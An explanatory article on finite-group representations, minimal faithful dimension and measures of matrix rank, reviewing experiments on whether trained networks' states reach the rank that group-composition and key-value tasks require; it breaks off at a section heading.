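# Faithful Representations and Rank-Deficient Solutions in Networks with Low Training Loss

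## Group representations, minimum dimensions and how rank is measured

A neural network stores what it has computed about its input in an internal state, which spans some number of independent directions. A rank-deficient solution is a trained solution whose state spans fewer directions than the structure of the task needs. For most tasks, the number needed is unknown. Finite groups are an exception because representation theory, a branch of algebra, gives the size of the smallest matrices that can represent each group without losing any of its structure. Researchers can compare the number of directions in a trained network's state with that size. They disagree on whether a network can use fewer directions and still reach a low training loss, and on whether the number of directions is the right measure.

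Success at the training length can leave open what a network has learned. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running state, to follow three objects through a series of rearrangements. Training started with two rearrangements and worked up to 60. A two-layer Mamba-3, a recent design, completed that training but fell below 90% accuracy at length 100, the first longer length tested. A two-layer tanh RNN, a much older design, still passed at length 1,000. Both results are the best of 81 runs. Both networks did well at the length they trained on, but only the tanh RNN had learned something close to the rule. Chung and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that build up in the state, so the case is not evidence about rank.

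Saying that the tanh RNN represents the task "faithfully" is ambiguous, because the word has two meanings here. Zhang and Li (2026) use the everyday sense, true to the thing represented, when they warn in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that strong prediction does not imply faithful recovery of the underlying states. In algebra, a faithful representation is injective, meaning that it sends different group elements to different matrices. The phrase "faithful representation" always carries the algebraic sense.

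### Groups and the composition task

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. It has an identity element e that changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The number of elements is the group's order. The rearrangements of three objects form the group S3, which has order 6. Its elements are e, the three swaps (12), (13) and (23), and the two cycles (123) and (132). The cycle (123) moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The rearrangements of four objects form S4, which has order 24.

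In the group composition task, also called the word problem, a network receives a sequence of group elements and must output their product. Chung and colleagues give an example in S3. With the convention that the right-hand factor acts first, the inputs (12), (23), (12) have the running products (12), (123), (13). Swapping the first two inputs changes the second product from (123) to (132), so a network cannot solve the task by counting how often each element occurred. S3 is the smallest non-abelian group, meaning the smallest in which the order of the elements can affect their product.

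The task looks artificial, and researchers chose it partly for that reason. But many natural problems of tracking a changing situation, such as simulating a finite automaton or evaluating a Boolean expression, reduce to composing permutations of five or more objects, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Their language models, all trained on the same task, each learned one of two mechanisms, and which one a model learned sometimes made a large difference to its performance on long sequences.

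Much of what follows depends on partial knowledge of a group element, which cosets describe exactly. A subgroup H is a subset of the group that is itself a group. For any element q, the right coset Hq is the set of all products hq with h in H. The right cosets divide the group into classes of equal size. For H = {e, (12)} in S3, the right cosets are {e, (12)}, {(23), (123)} and {(13), (132)}, so knowing only an element's coset narrows six possibilities to two.

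A subgroup H is normal when its right cosets Hq and left cosets qH coincide. The cosets then multiply consistently and form a smaller group, the quotient. The subgroup {e, (12)} is not normal. Its second coset contains (23) and (123), but (23) times (23) is e, in the first coset, while (23) times (123) is (13), in the third. The product of the second coset with itself is therefore not well defined. The subgroup {e, (123), (132)} is normal, and its two cosets are the even permutations (products of an even number of swaps) and the odd ones, which multiply by the usual rules of parity.

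Zhang and Li distinguish networks that take in one element at a time from networks that combine summaries of whole stretches of the sequence. The first type can track the cosets of any subgroup H, because multiplying a coset on the right gives another coset of H: (Hq)x = H(qx). The second type can track cosets only if the subgroup is normal. They report that trained networks track cosets of both normal and non-normal subgroups.

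### What a representation can lose

A representation of a group G is a map ρ from group elements to invertible matrices that respects multiplication:

ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h) for all g and h in G.

The dimension d of a representation ρ is the size of its matrices, which are d × d. Its kernel is the set of elements that ρ sends to the identity matrix. Two elements g and h have the same matrix exactly when gh⁻¹ lies in the kernel, which means they are in the same coset of it. So ρ is faithful exactly when the kernel contains only the identity element e. The kernel is always a normal subgroup, so a representation that is not faithful comes from a representation of the quotient by its kernel. The size of the kernel is the number of elements that share each matrix.

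S4 has representations in one, two and three dimensions that show what this means in practice.

The sign representation has dimension 1 and sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. It respects multiplication, but its kernel consists of all 12 even permutations. Each output corresponds to 12 permutations, so the output alone doesn't identify the element.

A two-dimensional representation of S4 loses less information about the group. Four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Every permutation of the four objects also permutes these splittings, which gives a map from S4 onto S3. S3 acts on the plane as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, so composing the two maps gives a two-dimensional representation of S4. Durham University's lecture notes *Character theory* use the same construction under the name "lifting". The representation sends e,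 (12)(34), (13)(24) and (14)(23) to the identity because they leave all three splittings in place. These four permutations form the normal subgroup V4.

The character of the representation, which gives the trace of each matrix, confirms the count. In a d-dimensional representation of a finite group, the trace equals d only for elements of the kernel. The character table in *Supercharacter theories for symmetric group:S4*, an entry in the online group theory reference Groupprops, gives the two-dimensional representation a value of 2 for the identity and for one conjugacy class of three elements, and lower values elsewhere. The kernel therefore has four elements, and the representation separates S4 into six cosets of four elements each.

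S4 has faithful representations in three dimensions. A cube has 24 rotations and four long diagonals. Each rotation permutes the diagonals, and each of the 24 permutations comes from exactly one rotation, so the rotation matrices are a faithful representation of S4. The three non-trivial elements of V4, which the two-dimensional representation maps to the identity, are half-turns about the axes through the centres of opposite faces. The symmetries of a tetrahedron, including reflections, give a second faithful three-dimensional representation; Groupprops' *Standard representation of symmetric group:S4* lists its kernel as trivial.

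A three-dimensional representation is not necessarily faithful. For example, combining the sign representation and the two-dimensional representation as diagonal blocks gives 3 × 3 matrices, but maps all four elements of V4 to the identity, because they are even permutations and act trivially in the two-dimensional representation. Counting dimensions can therefore rule out a faithful representation but cannot establish that one is present.

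### The smallest faithful dimension

The minimal faithful dimension of a group, d_min, is the size of the smallest real matrices that can represent it faithfully. For S3, d_min is 2. It cannot be 1 because 1×1 matrices always commute, and some elements of S3 do not.

The smallest faithful real representation of S4 has dimension 3; two dimensions are not enough. Up to a change of basis, a finite group of invertible 2 × 2 real matrices consists either of rotations alone or of equal numbers of rotations and reflections. A group of 24 such matrices would therefore contain a rotation that must be applied 12 or 24 times to return to the identity, but every permutation of four objects returns to the identity after at most four applications.

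The table gives the values for five groups that recur in research on state rank. The values come from *The Rank the Task Demands* (Larson, 2026), which tests experimentally whether the rank of a trained state matches d_min. S_n is the group of all permutations of n objects, and A_n is the group of even ones. A group is solvable if repeated quotients can break it into abelian pieces. Theorists use this property to sort composition tasks by difficulty.

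| Group | Order | d_min | Solvable | A representation of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 2 | yes | symmetries of an equilateral triangle |
| S4 | 24 | 3 | yes | rotations of a cube |
| A5 | 60 | 3 | no | rotations of an icosahedron |
| S5 | 120 | 4 | no | permutations of five coordinates that sum to zero |
| A6 | 360 | 5 | no | even permutations of six coordinates that sum to zero |

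The last two rows rest on a general construction. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles the coordinates of a vector. Every such matrix leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so that direction carries no information about the permutation. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional space of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, picture the result as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, which the group permutes. They call a representation irreducible when no smaller subspace is closed under all its matrices, and they note that every irreducible representation of S5 above dimension 1 is faithful. S4 lacks this property because its two-dimensional irreducible representation is not faithful.

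In the table d_min never falls as the order rises, but that is an accident of the selection. A cyclic group consists of the repetitions of a single element, like the hours on a clock. Every cyclic group of order three or more has d_min = 2, because its elements can act as rotations of the plane through multiples of one angle. The cyclic group of order 360 therefore needs two dimensions where A6, of the same order, needs five. (With complex numbers one dimension would do; the figures here assume real matrices.)

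Representing a large cyclic group in two dimensions requires high precision. Chung and colleagues place the states of a cyclic group of order k at equal intervals on a circle of radius r, so neighbouring points are 2r sin(π/k) apart. This distance is r for k = 6 but less than 0.02r for k = 360, where a small error is enough to turn one state into the next.

The minimum dimension d_min applies only to states that act by matrix multiplication. If a network only had to store which of the 24 elements of S4 it had reached, two dimensions would be enough, because each element could have its own point on a circle. But no set of fixed 2 × 2 matrices, one for each input, could move every point to its correct successor. Such matrices would amount to a faithful two-dimensional representation of S4, and none exists. Larson limits his claims in the same way. He trains networks towards a chosen representation,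 and the rank requirements he reports hold for that target and that way of scoring, not for every possible encoding.

### Rank and its smooth versions

Larson's networks write everything about the input sequence into one square matrix, the matrix state, and the output stage reads nothing else. For such a state "number of directions" has a precise meaning. Any matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. A rotation stretches nothing, so a 3 × 3 rotation matrix has singular values 1, 1, 1 and rank 3. (When the state is a vector instead of a matrix, a single state has no rank worth measuring, and researchers count directions across the states that many inputs produce.)

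In a trained network the plain rank is of little use. Singular values that ought to vanish come out small instead, and the rank counts each of them in full. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that varies smoothly. First divide each singular value by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution. Then take the exponential of that distribution's entropy:

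p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … )

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_k ln p_k )

Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Rescaling or rotating the matrix doesn't change it. They also interpret the effective rank as an average number of significant dimensions per vector in a product of random vectors. Multiplying R independent random vectors in M dimensions, with the singular values as their variances, component by component in every combination gives a product with M^R coefficients. Only some number K of these contribute noticeably, and for large R the R-th root of K approaches the effective rank.

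The stable rank is a second smooth measure, which uses squares and compares everything with the largest singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … ) / σ₁²

Suppose a state has singular values 1, 1 and 0.5. They sum to 2.5, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 1.055, and the effective rank is e^1.055, or about 2.87. The stable rank is (1 + 1 + 0.25) / 1 = 2.25. Other values of the third singular value give the following.

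| Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 2.87 | 2.25 |
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 3 | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three measures agree at the two extremes. In between, they can differ by more than half a unit on the same matrix, which is a problem when the goal is to distinguish rank 2 from rank 3. Halving the strength of one direction barely lowers the effective rank but removes most of that direction's contribution to the stable rank.

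Measuring rank does not show whether a network needs all the directions it uses, so some experiments impose a rank cap, which limits the rank of the state at every training step. The results are usually scored by the cosine similarity between the state and its target. This is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, divided by the product of their lengths, where a matrix's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It equals 1 when the matrices match up to a positive scale factor. Recovery at 0.9, written rec@0.9, is the share of test cases whose cosine similarity with the true value exceeds 0.9.

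A cap on the state's rank limits this score before any training begins. Suppose the target has d singular values equal to 1, as a rotation does, and the state matches k of those directions and is zero in the rest. The entry-by-entry products then sum to k, the lengths are √k and √d, and the cosine is k / √(kd) = √(k/d). Larson proves that no matrix of rank k scores higher. For a rank-2 state and a cube rotation, this cosine ceiling is √(2/3), or about 0.816.

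### Loss, basins and generalisation

The training loss is the average penalty on the training examples, so what counts as low depends on the penalty. Larson uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, and a rank-2 state trained to match cube rotations can never bring this loss below about 0.18. Chung and colleagues, like Zhang and Li, use cross-entropy, where the network assigns a probability to each possible product and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the correct product's probability. For S4, a uniform guess gives a loss of ln 24, about 3.18. A network that recovers only parity, and assigns equal probability to the 12 remaining candidates, has a loss of ln 12, or 2.48. One that recovers only the coset of V4 has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Solutions like these, which identify the coset of a normal subgroup but not the element within it, are called quotient solutions.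 Cross-entropy depends on whether the output stage can distinguish the states, not on their rank as such.

Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss. A basin is a region of parameter space from which training leads to the same set of solutions. If low-rank solutions have a basin, a network that starts there will end with too few directions even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Measuring the network's final state cannot show whether such basins exist or how hard they are to leave, because both depend on what happens during training.

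Generalisation is performance beyond the training examples, and composition tasks can test it in several ways. The easiest test uses new sequences of a familiar length. Plain memorisation is not enough to pass it, since S3 alone allows about 5 × 10⁴⁶ sequences of length 60, while Chung and colleagues generated 10,000 training sequences for each stage of their curriculum. Longer sequences are a harder test, and Mamba-3 and the tanh RNN differed in how well they handled them. Repeated application is harder again in one respect, because the network's operator for an element is applied repeatedly to its own output, and any flaw in the operator has an effect each time.

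Small errors in a representation can grow when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose a network represents the cycle (123) as a rotation of the plane through 121 degrees instead of 120. For a single application, the cosine similarity with the true matrix is 0.9998, and the error would barely affect any ordinary loss. After 60 applications, the error has grown to 60 degrees, and the state lies exactly halfway between two elements. Chung and colleagues prove that networks whose update is affine in the state (a linear map plus a constant) cannot remove such errors. If the update returns every state to itself after a loop of inputs, it also preserves any displacement along the directions that separate the states. The result does not determine how soon a network fails. Mamba-3 is affine and did not get past a sequence length of 60 on S3, while another two-layer affine network in the same comparison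 reached 1,000.

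## The view that a task fixes the rank and training finds it

On this view, the structure of a task sets a minimum rank for a network's state. A network restricted to a lower rank cannot reach the lowest possible loss, and a network that could use a higher rank ends training at about the minimum, even though the loss has no term for rank. Theorists have proved that the minimum exists under conditions they can state exactly. Whether training reaches it has to be tested by experiment, and most of the direct evidence comes from two 2026 papers by Samuel Larson of the company Pebble ML.

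### Storing independent pairs

The simplest case with a provable minimum is a linear associative memory. This is a matrix Z that stores pairs of vectors, so that multiplying Z by a key returns the matching value. Suppose Z stores K pairs, no key is a combination of the other keys, and no value is a combination of the other values. Line up the keys as the columns of one matrix and the values as the columns of another. If every value comes back exactly, then

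Z × (matrix of keys) = (matrix of values).

The matrix of values has K independent columns, so its rank is K. These columns are outputs of Z, and a product of two matrices never has a higher rank than either factor, so the rank of Z is at least K. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (Larson, 2026) credits this argument to papers that Kohonen and Anderson published in 1972.

The bound applies only when recall must be exact. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a more forgiving rule, argmax decoding, which picks from a fixed list the candidate that has the largest inner product with the output. This rule tolerates considerable interference from other stored pairs, as long as the right candidate still scores highest. They prove that a matrix of rank m can store roughly m × d pairs of random d-dimensional vectors (up to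 logarithmic factors), whereas exact recall allows only m. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, also stress that capacity depends sharply on how retrieval is defined. A claim that a task needs a certain rank is therefore incomplete without the rule for reading or scoring the state.

### What missing rank costs

The bound for pairs rules out a perfect score, but a network could still come very close to one. Yoon (2026), in *The Entropic Bound for Transformers*, gives a lower limit on the error itself. The setting is a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer (the network design behind most language models) combines information from different positions in a sequence. The input X has T rows, one for each position, and each row has d numbers. The model outputs AXV, where A mixes the positions and V transforms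 the numbers within each row. The data come from a model of the same form plus noise,

Y = A\*XV\* + E,

and A\* has rank r\*. Yoon's theorem concerns the excess risk, which is the expected squared error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. If A has a rank r below r\*, then for every choice of V

excess risk ≥ c × (s²ᵣ₊₁ + … + s²ᵣ\*), with c = λ × v².

The singular values of A\* in decreasing order are s₁, s₂, and so on. The bracket is the sum of the squares of those after the first r, which the best rank-r approximation leaves out. λ is the smallest variance of the inputs along any direction, and v is the smallest singular value of V\*.

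The theorem makes four assumptions. In plain words:

- The inputs average zero and vary along every direction.
- The noise averages zero, is equally strong everywhere and has nothing to do with the input.
- A\* has exactly r\* non-zero singular values, and the smallest of them is clearly above zero.
- V\* does not flatten any direction.

The noise is independent of the input, so it adds a fixed amount to the error, and the comparison depends only on the gap between A\*XV\* and AXV. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the rank-r matrix closest to A\* keeps the r largest singular values, and its squared distance from A\* is the sum of the squares of the others. The inputs and V\* can shrink this gap by at most the factor c.

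The result depends mostly on the assumption about the inputs. If they never vary along some direction, λ is zero and the theorem implies no penalty. For example, if A\* has rank 3 but the columns of X always lie in the same plane, a matrix of rank 2 can reproduce the effect of A\* on every input that occurs. The required rank therefore depends on both the task and the distribution of inputs, and training on only some of the directions does not push a network to represent the rest. The size of the singular values matters too. Leaving out a direction with a singular value of 0.1 raises the loss by only a hundredth as much as leaving out one with a singular value of 1, and training may well stop before the difference shows. Group representations by rotations and reflections avoid this problem because all their singular values equal 1.

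Yoon checked the theorem on a synthetic task with r\* = 3. The excess risk was 28.5 at rank 1, 8.8 at rank 2 and 0.0002 at rank 3, with almost no further improvement at ranks 4 to 6. A model with no limit on its rank, trained from small initial weights, reached an effective rank of 2.97 after a correction for sampling noise. These results match the view's predictions, but the last one has weaker theoretical support than the penalty does. Yoon only sketches a proof that gradient descent recovers r\*, using work on matrix factorisation that assumes vanishingly small initial weights.

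The result did not carry over directly to real attention, which computes a new mixing matrix for each input and so cannot equal a fixed A\*. On a task with a fixed rank-3 mixing matrix, an attention-like model had an excess risk of 69.4 at rank 3, and removing the limit on its rank barely changed this (69.0). Yoon therefore redefined the required rank as the lowest rank of the query-key matrix, from which attention computes its mixing weights, and generated data from attention layers in which that rank was known. The threshold then reappeared for every rank from 2 to 8. Having one rank too few added between 436 and 578 to the excess risk, while the correct rank added nothing measurable. Models without a limit ended with effective ranks close to the true ones (for example, 3.91 for a true rank of 4). Adding softmax, the normalisation that real attention uses, reduced the excess risk from one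 missing rank to about 2.5, but the threshold remained.

The relation disappeared on real text. Yoon trained small transformers on six kinds of text, including Shakespeare, program code and music notation, and estimated the required rank for each from the data. These estimates correlated at −0.27 with the ranks of the trained models. The trained ranks correlated more strongly with final loss, at −0.79, so models that fitted their text better tended to have higher ranks. So far, the theorem describes only synthetic tasks whose data come from a model of the same form as the one being trained.

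### Larson's key-value experiment

Larson's work on rank began with a negative result. In *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026), he inserted a 16 × 16 matrix into the reasoning steps of GPT-2 and trained it on ProsQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles. Cutting the matrix down to rank 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, although it should have lowered accuracy if the matrix held several lines of reasoning at once. Three runs that differed only in random seed ended with effective ranks of about 4, 12 and 13 and accuracies between 79% and 83%.

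This counts less against the view than it seems to, because the puzzles have a rank-1 solution, and the view doesn't predict what rank training will reach when the task sets no minimum above 1. The truncation test was also weak. Larson ran it on an ordinary GPT-2, which had no matrix, by reshaping part of its internal activity into one, and accuracy was just as flat. The network may not have depended on the positions he altered.

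Larson next chose a task with a provable minimum. Each episode presents K new key-value pairs, so the network's parameters cannot memorise them. A transformer reads the pairs and writes one d × d matrix Z. The prediction for a key is the product of Z and that key, with no learned component after Z, and the loss is the cosine distance between the prediction and the true value. To check that no information reached the output by another route, Larson corrupted the stored input after the network had written Z, and the output remained bit-for-bit identical.

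With a 16 × 16 state, effective rank rose with every increase in K across the ten values he tried from 1 to 16. It was 2.42 for one pair, 8.20 for eight and 15.09 for sixteen. Nothing in the loss rewarded or penalised rank. For up to three pairs, effective rank was clearly higher than the task required. Beyond 16 pairs, when the state no longer had room for them all, effective rank levelled off and then fell.

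Rank rose with K, but the networks may not have needed the higher rank, so Larson trained others with a rank cap. For d = 8 and K = 4, recovery at 0.9 was at most 0.0004 under a cap of 3 and 0.97 under a cap of 4. The jump occurs exactly at the bound for exact recall, and this is the clearest single result in favour of the view.

Training on cosine loss also contributes to the near-total failure at rank 3, since the bound alone would allow a much better score. A rank-3 state can store three of the four pairs perfectly and lose the fourth, for a recovery of 0.75. If the four values are perpendicular to one another, it can instead spread the error evenly, so that every output has a cosine similarity of √(3/4), or 0.866, with its true value. Training favours the even spread because it raises the average cosine from 0.75 to 0.866, but this leaves all four pairs just short of the threshold.

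With more pairs, the same arithmetic can give a cosine above 0.9. For eight pairs and a cap of 7, an even spread yields √(7/8), or 0.935. Larson trained such networks on a related task in which the pairs form a cycle. Two of the three runs hit a numerical instability, but the one that converged had a mean cosine of 0.93 and recovered 99.6% of the queries when he applied the matrix once. With six or more pairs, recovery at 0.9 may therefore fail to reveal a single missing direction, although the loss still can. This may partly explain why, at d = 16 and K = 12, Larson saw recovery climb gradually with the cap instead of jumping.

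Enough rank did not guarantee success either. Larson enlarged the state while keeping the encoder's width fixed and setting K to a quarter of d. At d = 32, effective rank reached 91–97% of the target, but recovery was between 0.41 and 0.65 after 100,000 steps. At d = 64, recovery was zero in a single run. Some runs that failed at smaller sizes only needed more training. In the cycle task with eight pairs, one of five runs had converged after 20,000 steps and four of five after 40,000. The runs that failed at larger d had stopped improving. All these networks had fewer than a million parameters, so the experiment shows that small networks can find the required rank, but gives some reason to doubt that they still do as the state grows.

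### Five groups

Larson then replaced the number of pairs with the minimal faithful dimension d_min, using the groups S3, S4, A5, S5 and A6. The network, again a transformer that writes a single square matrix, reads a word, which is a sequence of one to eight group elements. It has to produce the matrix of their product in a faithful representation of dimension d_min. The matrix it writes is both its state and its answer, and the loss is the cosine distance between that matrix and the target.

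The state is two rows and two columns larger than the representation. Without the extra rows and columns, the networks could not have exceeded d_min, so finding that they matched it would have meant little. Larson used two versions of the target, one with an identity matrix in the extra block, which adds two to the target's rank, and one with zeros there.

| Group | d_min | Seeds | Effective rank of the part that represents the group (identity in the spare block) | Effective rank of the whole state (zeros in the spare block) |
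|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 2 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.82 |
| S4 | 3 | 5 | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| A5 | 3 | 5 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| S5 | 4 | 3 | 3.59 | 3.77 |
| A6 | 5 | 3 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The seed counts total 19 and cover only the runs with the identity block. The last column averages four further runs for each group. All 19 runs fell within 30% of d_min, the range Larson had set beforehand, but his method of isolating the relevant part of the state made values above d_min impossible. Values in the last column could exceed d_min, but the networks barely used the two additional dimensions available to them.

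The order of the five groups by learned rank matches their order by d_min as closely as the tie between S4 and A5 allows, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.975. But with only five groups, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance in 8 of the 120 possible orderings, so Larson counts the match only as supporting evidence.

When the spare block of the target was an identity matrix, the effective rank of the whole state rose to 3.77 for S3, 4.84 for S4 and 6.72 for A6, close to d_min + 2 each time. Only the target had changed, so the trained rank in this experiment follows the rank of the matrix that the network has to output. The trained rank in the table matches d_min because Larson chose a target of that size. A network trained towards the 5 × 5 permutation matrices of S5 would presumably have ended near rank 5, although d_min is 4. The experiment supports the claim that training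 finds the rank of a given target without using much more, but it does not show that a network trained without a prescribed encoding of the group would reach d_min.

### S4 against A5

S4 and A5 both have d_min = 3, but S4 is solvable and A5 is not, so A5 might have needed a state of higher rank. Larson wanted to show that the ranks were the same. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because failing to find a difference may just mean there was too little data. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as some margin, and the experimenter has to reject that assumption in both directions.

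Larson set the equivalence margin at 0.5, half the distance between consecutive possible values of d_min. With five seeds per group, the mean difference in effective rank was 0.019, with a standard error of 0.037. The two test statistics were 13.1 and 14.1, above the 1.87 needed to declare equivalence. A simulation he ran beforehand indicated that the test would reliably avoid declaring equivalence if the true difference were one full rank.

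The result is statistically firm, but we would expect it from any two networks that fit their targets well, because both targets are 3 × 3 rotation matrices with singular values 1, 1 and 1. The open question was whether training would fit A5 as closely as S4, and it did on words of up to eight elements. The difficulty that theorists associate with non-solvable groups like A5 concerns sequences of growing length, which the test does not cover.

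### The cosine ceiling and the rank-cap test

To test whether the networks needed the rank they used, Larson capped the rank at d_min − 1, d_min and d_min + 1 throughout training. He first used a target with the identity in the spare block, which was uninformative, and then replaced the identity with zeros. At the lowest cap, the outcome is determined before training because the cosine cannot exceed √(k/d), which can be proved in three steps.

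Let the target T have d singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For the groups, d is d_min. Let M be any matrix of rank at most k, where k ≤ d, with singular values m₁, …, m_k. The length of M is ‖M‖ = √(m₁² + … + m_k²). The cosine similarity of M and T is ⟨M, T⟩ / (‖M‖‖T‖), where ⟨M, T⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

1. Von Neumann's trace inequality limits ⟨M, T⟩ to the sum of the products of matching singular values, with both sets in decreasing order. The first k singular values of T are all 1, so ⟨M, T⟩ ≤ m₁ + … + m_k.
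2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, k numbers with a fixed sum of squares have their largest sum when they are all equal. Hence m₁ + … + m_k ≤ √k × ‖M‖.
3. The length of the target is ‖T‖ = √d. Dividing gives

cosine similarity ≤ (√k × ‖M‖) / (‖M‖ × √d) = √(k/d).

At one rank below d_min, the ceiling is 0.707 for S3, 0.816 for S4 and A5, 0.866 for S5 and 0.894 for A6. These are all below the 0.9 threshold for recovery, so a network capped at that rank could not have recovered a single word, however long it trained. Larson allowed each state one overall rescaling and one change of basis before scoring, but neither can raise the rank of a matrix, so the ceiling still applies. The result depends partly on the threshold. For a group with d_min = 6, the ceiling would be √(5/6), or 0.913, and some recovery would be possible at one rank below d_min.

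The table gives the share of words recovered at 0.9, averaged over four seeds. Larson's criterion for success was that networks capped at d_min reach 90% of the recovery of an uncapped network. He computed this threshold from four uncapped runs for S5. For the other groups, he computed it from only the first uncapped run, before the further seeds ran.

| Group | Ceiling at d_min − 1 | Cap d_min − 1 | Cap d_min | Cap d_min + 1 | No cap | Bar |
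|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.495 |
| S4 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.625 | 0.585 |
| A5 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.630 |
| S5 | 0.866 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.675 | 0.608 |
| A6 | 0.894 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.688 | 0.650 | 0.585 |

The column of zeros is the most striking part of the table but the least informative. Larson himself treats it as a check on the measuring procedure, since any recovery there would have exposed a leak. In those runs, the cosine for the first seed of each group was between 86% and 95% of the best possible score, so training had made good use of the available directions.

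Recovery at d_min is the finding that could have turned out differently. The ceiling there is 1 and a perfect solution exists, but gradient descent might need extra rank to reach it, even if the final solution doesn't. In all five groups, networks capped at exactly d_min passed the bar, and removing the cap brought no consistent gain.

Passing the bar means doing about as well as an uncapped network, and the uncapped networks recovered only about two thirds of the words. The sample was also small. Larson scored 20 words per run, so each figure in the table is based on 80 words, and A5 cleared its bar by fewer than two of them. The S3 result is the weakest. None of the first-seed S3 runs reached the validation accuracy that Larson had set as a sign of convergence, and only two of the four seeds reached 90% of their uncapped counterpart's score. If Larson had computed the bar from all four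 uncapped S3 runs, it would have been 0.574, and S3 would have missed it by about one word. The S5 runs also failed the convergence check at first, and Larson repeated them with 20,000 training steps instead of 8,000, under a plan he registered before the repeat.

The ceiling implies a lower bound on the loss that depends on neither the threshold nor the number of words. A state with one direction too few has a cosine loss of at least 1 − √((d − 1)/d), which is 0.29 for S3, 0.18 for S4 and A5, 0.13 for S5 and 0.11 for A6. In this setting, missing rank therefore shows up in the loss for every network and every training method. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/(2d) as the dimension d grows, so for large representations the added loss would be harder to tell from ordinary training error.

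Larson ran all these experiments on synthetic tasks with small networks, and there is no known independent replication of either the key-value or the group results.

### Evidence without a prescribed target

The main weakness of the five-group experiment is that Larson supplied the representation, so it is useful to look at networks that had to find one. In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network that updates its state by a product of reflections, without giving it a target matrix. Two reflections make a rotation, and S4 is the group of rotations of a cube, so two reflections per element are enough in principle. With two, the network handled S4 sequences much longer than the 128 elements it was trained on. Siems and colleagues found one unit whose two steps both acted as reflections for all 24 permutations. Three directions accounted for over 95%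 of the variance in the vectors that set the mirror planes, which agrees with d_min = 3. However, this is one unit in one design, and they measured the vectors that drive the updates, not the state.

*Relational Composition as Parallel Transport* (Sarkar, Mukherjee and Sato, 2026) proves a theorem that supports the minimum itself without prescribing a target. The theorem applies to a network whose state is a vector of d numbers and which multiplies the state by a fixed rotation or reflection matrix for each input element. The readout assigns each group element its own convex region of the state space, meaning a region that contains the line segment between any two of its points. A linear layer followed by choosing the highest score does this. If such a network gives the right product for every finite sequence, then d is at least d_min. If d equals d_min, the learned matrices must form a faithful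 representation.

A network may reach several different states for the same group element. The average of these states lies in the region for that element, because the region is convex, so different elements have different averages. An input that multiplies one group element into another moves the states of the first to states of the second, and therefore moves the first average to the second. The learned matrices thus act on the averages exactly as the group does, with different elements acting differently. This gives a faithful representation on the space that the averages span, which must have at least d_min dimensions.

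Sarkar and colleagues also trained networks at the minimum width. They tested eight groups, including Q8, which has only 8 elements but needs four dimensions, and A5, which has 60 and needs three. Networks of the predicted width could fit every group, though some lost accuracy on long sequences; accuracy on S5 fell to 84% at length 300. They compared widths more closely on A4 and D4 (the symmetries of a square), allowing only rotations, so that both groups need three dimensions. Of the runs that fitted short sequences, all 17 at width 3 stayed correct on every test sequence up to length 1,000, compared with 7 of 18 at width 6. In twelve separate runs at width 3, they rounded the learned matrices to nearby exact ones, which generated a group of the right size every time.

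These results are more general than Larson's about what a network needs, because the network was free to choose its encoding. They are less informative about whether training finds the minimum unaided, because Sarkar and colleagues fixed the width in advance. However, two of their wider networks, which had a different kind of readout, settled into fewer dimensions than they had available. Sarkar and colleagues do not repeat Larson's experiments, and they point out that the rank he found necessary is the rank of the target he prescribed.

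The theorem depends on the readout, just as the bound for stored pairs depends on exact recall. Sarkar and colleagues prove that a readout that also uses products of pairs of state entries can sometimes work with fewer than d_min dimensions. In their experiments, 2 of 12 networks with such a readout learned to track a group of 36 elements in four dimensions, although the group's d_min is five. The two wider networks that settled into fewer dimensions had the same readout and task. They used only four of their five dimensions, although five are enough for a faithful representation.

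## The view that training loss can be met with too little rank

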